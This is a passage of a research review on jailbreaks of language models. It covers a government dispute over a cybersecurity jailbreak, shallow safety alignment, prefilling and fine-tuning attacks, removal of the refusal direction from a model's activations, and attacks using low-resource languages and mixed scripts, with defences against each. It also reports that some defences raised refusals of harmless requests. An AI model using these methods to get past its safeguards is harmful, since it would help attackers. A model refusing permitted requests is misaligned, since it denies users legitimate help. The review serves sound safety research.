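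The Commerce Department did not publish its own threshold, but its stated concern suggests a lower one than Anthropic's. An intelligence service has skilled staff and plenty of time. It might need only a few serious vulnerabilities, so a jailbreak that unlocks a single ability could be enough. Universality matters more for an unskilled attacker, who needs the model's help at every stage.

That argument holds only if the jailbreak gives the attacker something new, and on this point the public evidence favours Anthropic. The company named the models that matched Fable 5's results, whereas Kessler and the officials who spoke to Fox Business cited no test results. However, the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers got from the model. If weaker models can reproduce those findings, the findings were not dangerous, but the same technique might have produced more serious ones on other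 software. Officials said the technique gave access to the model's full abilities, while Anthropic said it exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. To decide between these claims, someone would have to test the technique on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find.

Anthropic has since tried to turn its side of the argument into a common standard. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it drafted a scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The scale combines scores for four things:

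- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

If the first score is zero, the rating is zero, whatever the other scores are. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would rate as serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. The Amazon finding would also rate zero under this rule, if Anthropic's tests are right.

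Reviewers using the scale can raise a narrow jailbreak's rating, but never lower it, if a single output is dangerous enough, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. A weakness of the scale is that its baseline includes other companies' models. Once a competitor's product freely offers an ability, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in Fable 5 no longer counts. This is a sensible way to measure what one jailbreak adds, but if every company uses it, none is accountable for the overall increase in what attackers can do with available models.

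The order also raised the question of who should set the threshold. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department often uses is-informed letters, for example to restrict semiconductor sales to China, but had never issued one this broad. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls it odd that the department relied on a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries to restrict all foreign nationals. Export control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover remote access, which is how most customers use these models.

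The executive order from early June directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't take part. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first.

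In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which match or exceed Mythos 5 at hacking. Fable 5.1's safeguards are designed to block the same risky exchanges as before, except that they let users search source code for vulnerabilities. That search was much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to do in June.

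## How refusal works inside the model: the first words of a reply

Tests of deployed systems measure how long a safeguard holds, but they can't explain why a refusal fails. Researchers need access to a model's internals to explain that, so most of the evidence comes from small open models. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a reply. They call this shallow alignment and use it to explain why forced openings, adversarial suffixes, repeated sampling and fine-tuning can all defeat refusals.

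### Measuring how deep safety training goes

Qi and colleagues compared aligned models with their base models, which have gone through pretraining but no later training to follow instructions or refuse. At each position in a reply, both models give every possible next token a probability. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

D = Σᵥ p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v)),

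where p(v) is the aligned model's probability for token v and q(v) is the base model's. The divergence is zero if the models agree completely, and large if the aligned model favours tokens that the base model makes unlikely.

Suppose that a reply begins with either a refusal or an answer, and that the aligned model refuses 98% of the time and the base model 10%. Then D = 0.98 ln(0.98/0.10) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.90), or about 2.2. If the aligned model refused 50% of the time and the base model 55%, D would be only about 0.005.

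The researchers measured the divergence along harmful answers that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo had written to the 330 requests in HEx-PHI, a benchmark covering 11 kinds of misuse. At each position, the aligned model and the model with no safety training both received the request and the harmful answer up to that point, and predicted the next token. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model's predictions are much closer to those of the model with no safety training.

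Refusals open in very uniform ways. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the HEx-PHI requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability in Large Language Models*, found that all of the model's refusals to a set of 50 harmful requests began with the token "I". Based on this, they built a defence that picks the first token of every reply from those that usually start the model's refusals, then lets the model generate the rest of the reply.

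Qi and colleagues then gave base models only the start of a refusal and let them continue. The table shows the percentage of requests that got a reply that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Forced opening | Llama 2 7B, base | Gemma 7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

With no forced opening, the aligned versions scored 0% and 2.1%. A base model made to start with the longest opening therefore looks about as safe as an aligned one, although nobody has trained it to refuse. This is probably because people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" in ordinary text rarely go on to do what they were asked. Safety training can use this pattern by making the opening likely and relying on what the model learned in pretraining for the rest.

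### Why training changes mainly the opening

The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁),

where h₁ is the answer's first token. Qi and colleagues point out that training can bring the whole product down to zero by reducing only the first factor. Such a model would never start a harmful answer by itself, but it might finish one with certainty if somebody else supplied h₁.

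Ordinary safety training does little to prevent this. People who write example replies put the refusal at the start and almost never write a reply that begins with harmful instructions and then breaks off. Reinforcement learning scores the model on replies it generates itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what would follow. Gu and colleagues add that developers penalize drift from the earlier model, which favours small changes in a few places.

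*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) makes the argument mathematically. It proves that, under certain assumptions about the base model's predictions, the training signal stays concentrated on early tokens throughout training.

The shallowness of safety training is a matter of degree, though. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe reply. At positions 20 to 100, a standard method lowered it by 3.3 on average, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely if the logarithm is natural. Training in stages lowered it by 9.0, which makes a typical token about 8,100 times less likely. Standard training did affect tokens past the opening in these models, but much less than staged training did. Making one particular harmful text unlikely doesn't guarantee safety, because the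 model could write a different one.

### Forced openings and fine-tuning

Wei and colleagues asked the model to begin its reply by agreeing. An attacker who controls how the reply is generated can instead write its first words and let the model continue, which researchers call a prefilling attack. Anyone running an open model can do this, and in 2024 Anthropic also let customers write the start of Claude's reply. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer to Llama 2 7B Chat, the attack success rate was 42.1%, and it rose to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

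The same account applies to adversarial suffixes, since Zou and colleagues search for a string that makes an agreeable opening likely. It also helps explain why repeated sampling works, because the model sometimes picks an unusual first token by chance and continues from there.

Fine-tuning can change the opening permanently. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The aligned model had given the first tokens of those answers very low probabilities, so those tokens had the largest effect on the weight updates, and the fine-tuned model's predictions moved furthest from the original's there. This is good evidence that the change begins in the opening, but it doesn't show that all the damage comes from there, because the training changed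 later predictions too.

### Training on recoveries from a bad start

One remedy is to train the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues built training examples from 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the reply was a refusal from the start. Otherwise, it began with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched abruptly to a refusal. To keep the model useful, they also included harmless requests paired with the model's own earlier answers.

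| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Suffix search, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Suffix search, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Among the attacks tested on HEx-PHI requests, success fell by the largest proportion for forced openings, which closely resemble the training examples. Suffixes still worked on nearly a fifth of requests, so either the search produced suffixes that got past the refusal another way or the model did not recover reliably enough.

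All the forced openings in this test were also shorter than the longest ones in training. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tried much longer ones. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, a Gemma 2 9B model with this kind of recovery training refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with at most 1.3% for the original model. Recovery training therefore has some effect far into a reply, but an attacker can weaken it by supplying more text.

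### Limiting change in the first tokens

The other remedy protects the opening during fine-tuning. In ordinary fine-tuning, every token of a training example pulls on the model's weights. Qi and colleagues multiplied each token's pull by

w = 2 / (1 + e^(βd)),

where d is the log of how many times more likely the token has become since fine-tuning began, and β sets how strict the limit is. At the start d is zero and w is 1, so training proceeds normally. If a token has become about seven times more likely, d is 2. With β at 2 the weight is then only about 0.04, and the training almost stops pushing, whereas with β at 0.1 the weight is still 0.90. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

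The table shows attack success rates after three kinds of malicious fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2: ordinary → limited (%) | Gemma 1.1: ordinary → limited (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests with answers | 88.9 → 4.6 | 81.6 → 1.9 |
| Examples of a totally obedient assistant | 79.5 → 8.1 | 83.6 → 9.1 |
| Harmful answers tied to a trigger phrase, tested with the phrase | 90.9 → 10.9 | 82.3 → 1.9 |

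On Llama 2, a loose limit on every token left the success rate for the 100 harmful examples at 86.2%. A strict limit on every token cut it to 0.5% but also prevented useful learning. With that limit, the model solved 2.1% of school mathematics problems after fine-tuning on them, compared with 37.4% when only the opening had a strict limit. These results support the claim that the first tokens matter most.

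However, much of the method's effect came from raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without this gradual start, the success rate was 29.1% instead of 4.6% for the 100 harmful examples, and 69.6% instead of 8.1% for the obedient assistant. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmless dialogue summaries, the gradual start accounted for nearly all of the improvement. It cut the success rate from 23.4% to 3.8% on its own, while the limit alone left it at 23.1%.

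A company can impose such a limit only in its own fine-tuning service. An attacker might also leave the first words of the reply unchanged and train the model to comply after refusing.

### The refusal direction

Shallow alignment describes the model's output. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues studied the model's activations, the lists of numbers a network computes at each token and layer. In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, they found one direction in the activations that controls whether the model refuses.

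To find it, they took the average activation on harmful requests and subtracted the average on harmless ones, at the same layer and token position:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless).

Dividing r by its length gives a direction u of length 1. For an activation x, the dot product x · u measures how strongly x points in the refusal direction. Adding the direction and removing it are then simple operations:

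add: x′ = x + αu
remove: x′ = x − (x · u)u,

where α sets the strength. Adding the direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it throughout the network makes the model answer harmful ones.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose two harmful requests produce the activations (5, 5) and (3, 3), and two harmless ones produce (2, 0) and (0, 0). The averages are (4, 4) and (1, 0), so their difference is r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful requests score 7 and 4.2 along u, and the harmless ones score 1.2 and 0.

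Removing the direction from (5, 5) gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0. The result keeps the part of the request at right angles to u, so in a real model the attacker can hope to remove the refusal and keep the model's abilities. Adding the direction to the harmless activation (2, 0) with a strength of 5 gives (5, 4), which scores 6.2. That is within the range of the harmful requests, so the model would probably refuse.

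Arditi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction had little effect on models' other abilities. The method requires only the model's weights and two lists of requests, without harmful answers or further training. Arditi and colleagues also found that adversarial suffixes suppress the refusal direction, which fits Ball and colleagues' later finding that suffixes that push more strongly away from this direction work better on other requests.

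### One direction or several

A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned safety. In others, the model declined because a question was incomplete or because it couldn't do what the user asked. The researchers compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On Gemma 2 9B, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to 0.

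Even so, adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. Adding a direction more strongly made the model refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and this trade-off was much the same for every direction. The directions differed mainly in the style of the refusal, for example whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information.

Removing the safety direction, by contrast, almost eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Arditi's single direction is therefore effective for controlling safety refusals but does not fully explain how models decline requests. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal.

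A direction that controls a behaviour is not necessarily the whole mechanism behind it. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes a similar point about shallow alignment. The evidence comes from selected models, and finding some refusal behaviour in one place does not show that safety is just a filter added on top.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so subtracting the average activations for the two groups could pick up either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying cases in which a model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. According to their LessWrong post of the same title, activations at the last token of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while activations a few tokens later,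 after the markers that close the user's turn, grouped by whether the model refused.

The researchers then tested whether the two directions have different effects. They took a harmless request, added a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations in the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them in the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

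This shows that the directions differ, but it is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged. "No" is itself a refusal word, so pushing the model towards such words would make "No" more likely whatever its assessment. In reply to a reader's question, Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by directly producing refusal words, which would fit well with shallow alignment.

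The harmfulness signal also proved more durable than refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal but left the signal largely intact, and fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed the signal. A detector based on this signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. But Chua and colleagues found that hiding a request in program code or repeatedly rewording it can suppress the signal before the reply begins.

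A forced opening can't change the model's activations on the request, because it comes after the request and a model computes each token's activations only from the text up to that point. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports that forcing an agreeable opening on Qwen2.5 1.5B cut refusals from 100 out of 100 harmful requests to 3, although the harm signal at the end of the prompt was just as strong. Kwon then added the harm direction to the activations over the forced opening and the next 18 tokens of the reply. Adding it over the first half of this window restored refusals in 42% of cases, about as many as adding it throughout. Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it at a single token at the start restored 9%. The stretch that matters most is therefore early but longer than one token. Part of the effect is probably just disruption,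 since random directions of the same size restored 14% on average in a related test.

Kwon also tested whether the forced opening works by disabling a safety mechanism or just by giving the model text to continue. He blocked the early part of the reply from attending to the opening. In a base model with no safety training, this reduced harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention to other text left them at 64%. A base model has no refusal mechanism to disable, so most of the opening's effect seems to come from ordinary text prediction.

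Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that a model's activations also contain a strong safety signal far into a harmful reply. The signal is hard to detect at the latest word but becomes clear if one inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn. A simple classifier using the activations at that marker could tell harmful replies from harmless ones more than 99.5% of the time. It stopped nearly all harmful replies on the open models tested, even after 2,500 tokens.

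Another version of the defence needs no classifier. About every 100 tokens, the system makes a temporary copy of the reply, inserts the marker and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the real reply. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused over 95% of the time even after 500 harmful tokens. Without it, the refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 harmful tokens. The method works more by giving the model repeated chances to start a reply than by making its alignment deeper. A company can protect its own service this way, but anyone running an open model can leave the check out.

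### Whether reasoning models are still shallow

A reasoning model can decide to refuse in its chain of thought, so the refusal need not depend on the first words the user sees. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a short version of this step to two small models. Before each reply, the model assesses the user's intent and writes down a decision to comply or refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards it for choosing correctly at the end of a conversation. On five sets of multi-turn attacks, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Both models also refused more harmless requests. On one test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

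Ma and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the models before and after this training. The divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. By that measure, the training changed the model's output well beyond the first few tokens. But the outcome still depended on a short stretch of text, because overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe. An attacker who could write that line might therefore get around the defence, much as forcing the opening words of a reply gets around an ordinary model's refusal. The researchers tested only prepared attacks, not attackers who adapt to the defence.

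*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a refusal signal through the chains of thought that reasoning models write before they answer. In many poorly aligned models, the signal stayed strong while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. The study traced part of the drop to a few attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Further training on only the 1.7% of the usual safety data that showed the largest drops improved safety about as much as training on all of it.

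OpenAI's gpt-oss, which was trained with deliberative alignment, also remained vulnerable to forced openings. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that 25 tokens of a harmful answer were enough to cut its refusal rate from nearly 100% to below 10%. This may be because such an opening starts the model after the point where it would have reasoned about the request. These results suggest that reasoning can spread the decision whether to refuse over more text without reliably enabling the model to reverse it once a harmful answer has begun. Few studies have looked inside the strongest reasoning models, and *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) lists the interaction between jailbreaks and a model's reasoning as an open question.

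## Harmful requests in low-resource languages

Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalization applies to ordinary languages as well as ciphers. Models learn dozens of languages from pretraining text, but developers do most safety training in English. A low-resource language has little text in the training data. Researchers often define it as one that makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. Bengali falls below that limit, although it has about 285 million native speakers.

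### Translated requests in 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful English requests into 12 other languages. They sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at temperature 0, using no other jailbreak technique. They then translated the replies back into English and labelled them by hand. The table shows the results for some of the languages.

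| Language | Harmful answer (%) | Refusal (%) | Unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Italian | 0.6 | 99.2 | 0.2 |
| Hindi | 6.5 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Scottish Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |

The paper is best known for a success rate of 79%, but no single language reached that. The figure counts a request as a success if at least one of the last four languages in the table got a harmful answer, so the attacker has four tries. The average for one of these languages was 35%. If success in each language were independent of success in the others, four tries would work on

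1 − (1 − 0.53)(1 − 0.43)(1 − 0.29)(1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.84

of the requests. The observed rate is only slightly lower, so a request that failed in one language still had a good chance in the next.

Extra tries don't explain the gap between languages, because the same rule gives only 11% for four high-resource languages and 22% for four in between. None of those eight languages exceeded 15% by itself. But the extra tries matter when comparing translation with other attacks. AIM, the role-play prompt that Wei and colleagues tested, succeeded on 56% of the same requests in a single try, slightly more than Zulu did.

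GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong requests but gave harmful answers to only 29%. Often it identified the language or translated the request into English instead of answering. Sometimes it misinterpreted the request, for example by treating a "script" for hacking as the script of a play. Its harmful answers in low-resource languages were also less detailed than those it gave in English to the AIM jailbreak prompt.

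Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, tested the same version of GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT. They had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages, and used the resulting set, MultiJail, in two settings. In the "unintentional" setting, a user asks in their own language without trying to trick the model. In the "intentional" setting, an attacker puts the English AIM prompt before the translated request. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies.

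| Language of the request | GPT-3.5, plain | GPT-4, plain | GPT-3.5, with AIM | GPT-4, with AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 1.0 | 72.1 | 28.3 |
| High-resource (average of 3) | 4.3 | 3.6 | 81.9 | 40.2 |
| Medium-resource (average of 3) | 11.3 | 4.1 | 81.5 | 37.1 |
| Low-resource (average of 3) | 14.9 | 10.2 | 79.4 | 44.8 |

For plain requests, the unsafe rate was about three times as high in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, but not every language fit this pattern. On GPT-3.5, the rate was 28.3% for Bengali but 7.9% for Swahili, the same as for Vietnamese, a high-resource language. Without Bengali, the low-resource average would be below the medium-resource average.

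With AIM, the differences between the non-English languages mostly disappeared, probably because the role-play prompt itself caused most of the unsafe responses. When Deng and colleagues translated AIM as well, the average unsafe rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 80.9% to 58.7%, and it fell furthest in the low-resource languages. The model may have understood those languages too poorly to follow such a long prompt.

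Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies about how vulnerable GPT-4 was comes from their choice of languages. Both tested Bengali and found almost the same rate, 13.3% in one and 12.7% in the other. Yong and colleagues also tested much rarer languages, such as Zulu and Hmong, and these produced their highest rates.

### Conflicting results in 2026

Marx and Dunaiski reported in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (May 2026) that translation alone had mostly stopped working as a jailbreak. They tested seven commercial models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They sent 47 of the MultiJail requests in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, each as a single message. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili.

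They contrast this with the 83.49% rate for Swahili on GPT-3.5 in 2023 and conclude that safeguards have improved. However, the 83.49% comes from the intentional setting, which used the AIM prompt. The rate for plain Swahili requests was 7.94%, so the comparison doesn't show any improvement. The Zulu results are better evidence. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of plain Zulu requests in 2023, and none of the seven newer models exceeded 17.4%, although the requests were different.

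Conversations of several messages worked much better. Marx and Dunaiski translated 55 conversations from a collection in which people had already jailbroken models in English. Depending on the model, these produced harmful replies in 53% to 84% of cases in English, 60% to 78% in Afrikaans, 42% to 71% in Swahili, and 22% to 58% in Xhosa and Zulu, where the models also gave more irrelevant or garbled replies. The attack therefore did not require a rare language and was less effective in the rarest ones.

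The researchers attribute the lower rates in Xhosa and Zulu to bad machine translation. Success correlated closely with translation quality across languages (0.87 to 0.92), but the models probably also have a poor understanding of languages that Google Translate handles badly. The researchers then asked native speakers to correct the opening message and continue the conversation, adapting to the replies. Success rose by about 12 points in Xhosa, 13 in Zulu and 20 in Afrikaans, but also by 15 in English, which needed no translation. Much of the gain may therefore come from having a person steer the conversation. Success rates among the Zulu speakers ranged from 29% to 79%, so individual skill mattered a lot.

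A month later, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found a large gap between languages for plain translated requests. They tested three small open models in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each.

| Harmful requests refused (%) | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
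| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 |

The models refused only about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they were not refusing at random. Among the exceptions, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests in Amharic and 5.4% of harmless ones, so it made no useful distinction between them.

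Both 2026 studies tested Swahili, and the results help explain why the studies differ. The commercial models gave harmful replies to at most 13% of plain Swahili requests. Among the open models, Qwen refused only 23% of harmful Swahili requests and Llama 39%, but Gemma refused 86%, close to the commercial models' performance. The three open models are similar in size, so the developer's choice of training data and methods probably matters a great deal.

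Larger models may also refuse more of these requests. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) found that Qwen2.5 7B complied with 74.0% of harmful requests in Yoruba. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) used the same requests and safety judge and found 61.5% compliance for the 14B version. But the 14B model still complied with 88% in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, and 92% in Tajik.

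Marx and Dunaiski also used the companies' own interfaces, so their results can't show whether the model or a separate filter stopped a request.

The tests also differed. MultiJail has been public since 2023, so companies could have trained their models on it. Marx and Dunaiski kept only the requests that survived translation best, and they counted harmful replies, whereas Aziz and colleagues counted refusals. Some of the replies that Aziz and colleagues didn't count as refusals may therefore have been unclear rather than harmful, like many of GPT-4's in Hmong. Neither 2026 study ran the other's requests on its own models, so we can't tell how much each of these differences contributes.

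### Failing to recognize harm or failing to act on it

A model may answer a harmful request in Amharic because its activations do not distinguish the request from a harmless one, or because they do but this does not trigger a refusal. Aziz and colleagues argue that the second explanation fits most of the failures they studied.

They calculated a "harmfulness direction" v in the same way as a refusal direction, using only requests in the ten high-resource languages. The harmfulness score of a request x is then

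s(x) = h(x) · v,

where h(x) is the model's activation at the end of the prompt. They measured how often a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A useless score would manage this 50% of the time. In most languages the figure was above 85%, even where the model rarely refused, and the weakest low-resource results were still far better than chance.

However, harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses when the score exceeds 5. In English, harmful requests might score about 8 and harmless ones about 2. In Amharic, they might score 4 and 1. The score would still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model would refuse neither because both score below 5.

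If this is right, raising the score should restore refusals. Adding v to the activations restored them in many cases, and the low-resource languages required a larger addition than English. Removing v in the middle layers cut refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models.

A weak score cannot fully explain some of Qwen's failures. The researchers built a defence that detects harmful requests and adds v to them, then examined the harmful requests that the models still answered. In Gemma, the detector had missed 94% of these. In Qwen, it had caught 68% of them and added v, but the model answered anyway.

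The harmful requests came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The two sets differ in topic and style as well as harm, so the direction that separates them, and therefore the score, might partly reflect topic and style. Even if researchers can read harmfulness from a model's activations, the model may not use that information when it generates a reply.

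Wang and colleagues argue instead that models separate harmful and harmless requests poorly outside English. They found that the refusal direction is roughly parallel across languages and that removing the English direction suppressed refusals in other languages. They attribute non-English jailbreaks to overlap between harmful and harmless requests, which they measured with a silhouette score. The score is high when each group is tightly clustered and far from the other. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German.

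But the silhouette score poorly predicts which languages are vulnerable. On the same model, Yoruba scored 0.32, better than German, although the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. The two studies also measured different things, and two groups can overlap across thousands of dimensions taken together but still separate well along one well-chosen direction.

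Ivanova's results give more support to the opposing view. On Qwen2.5 14B, the separation was weakest in Bashkir and Tajik, where the model refused least. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. A stronger intervention might have reduced compliance further, since Aziz and colleagues found that rarer languages need one. Ivanova also found that the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer she used but resembled it more at later layers. The signal may therefore exist where the usual intervention doesn't reach it.

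Both explanations may be right, but for different languages. *Minionese* used a stricter test in which each harmless request was a copy of a harmful one with only the harmful phrases replaced, so a classifier could rely less on differences in topic and sentence structure. In languages with moderate resources, a simple classifier could still detect harmful requests from the activations of three open models, even when the models complied. In Yoruba and Zulu, its performance fell to near chance in the later layers. This suggests that models fail to act on a usable signal in many languages but lose the signal in the lowest-resource ones.

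### Mixing languages and scripts

An attacker can also combine languages in one request. *Minionese* translated only the words that made a request harmful and left the rest in English. On Llama 3.1 8B, this succeeded on 82% of requests with Yoruba and 85% with Zulu. Translating the whole request worked better in those languages (100% and 97%), but mixing was more consistent across languages. *Minionese* suggests that mixing disrupts how the model identifies the language, but this remains a guess because most of its activation measurements used fully translated requests.

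Changing the script of a harmful request can prevent refusals in languages that are otherwise well protected. When the researchers wrote Korean requests in Latin letters, Llama complied with 99% of them. Writing French requests in Cyrillic letters had almost no effect. These rates count every coherent reply that isn't a refusal, so they include replies based on a misunderstanding of the request.

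Commercial models from 2023 were also vulnerable to prompts that mixed languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, reports that Song and colleagues used such prompts to get past the safeguards of GPT-3.5 in 67% of cases and GPT-4 in 40%. A defence can't simply treat mixed text as suspicious, because many people, especially in Africa, mix languages in ordinary conversation.

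### Training, recalibration and filters

The most direct remedy is to train the model to refuse in more languages. Deng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 help write its own training data. They started with 50 English examples, 30% of them harmful requests with safe replies and the rest ordinary tasks, and the model translated these into nine languages. Fine-tuning on all 500 examples cut the unsafe rate for plain requests from 10.2% to 4.0%. The rate fell by a much smaller proportion under deliberate attack, from 80.9% to 60.0% with the AIM jailbreak prompt.

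But as the researchers raised the share of safety examples from none to 100%, average accuracy on two multilingual reasoning tests fell from 46.7% to 35.3%. They suggest this happened because the safety replies were too short and uninformative. Using a stronger model to write the examples can also make a model easier to jailbreak. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which training a smaller model on another model's refusals raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 points, because some of the refusals were ambiguous. Filtering those out made the increase smaller.

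Safety training in one group of languages does not necessarily make a model safe in others. SeaLLM-v2, a small model tuned for Southeast Asian languages, gave unsafe replies to 4.4% of MultiJail requests in Thai and 6.0% in Javanese, but 26.0% in Bengali and 30.5% in Swahili. Fine-tuning a model on a new language can also weaken its refusals, even when the data are harmless.

Some methods try to avoid needing safety examples in every language by using English or another well-protected language as an anchor. One method, MPO, trains the model so that its preference for safe over unsafe replies differs less between languages. Another pushes the model's internal representations of the same request in different languages to point in the same direction, and needs no example replies in the target language. But according to Lemofouet and colleagues, alignment training mainly helps languages that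 were already well represented in pretraining, so anchoring may be least effective for low-resource languages, which need it most.

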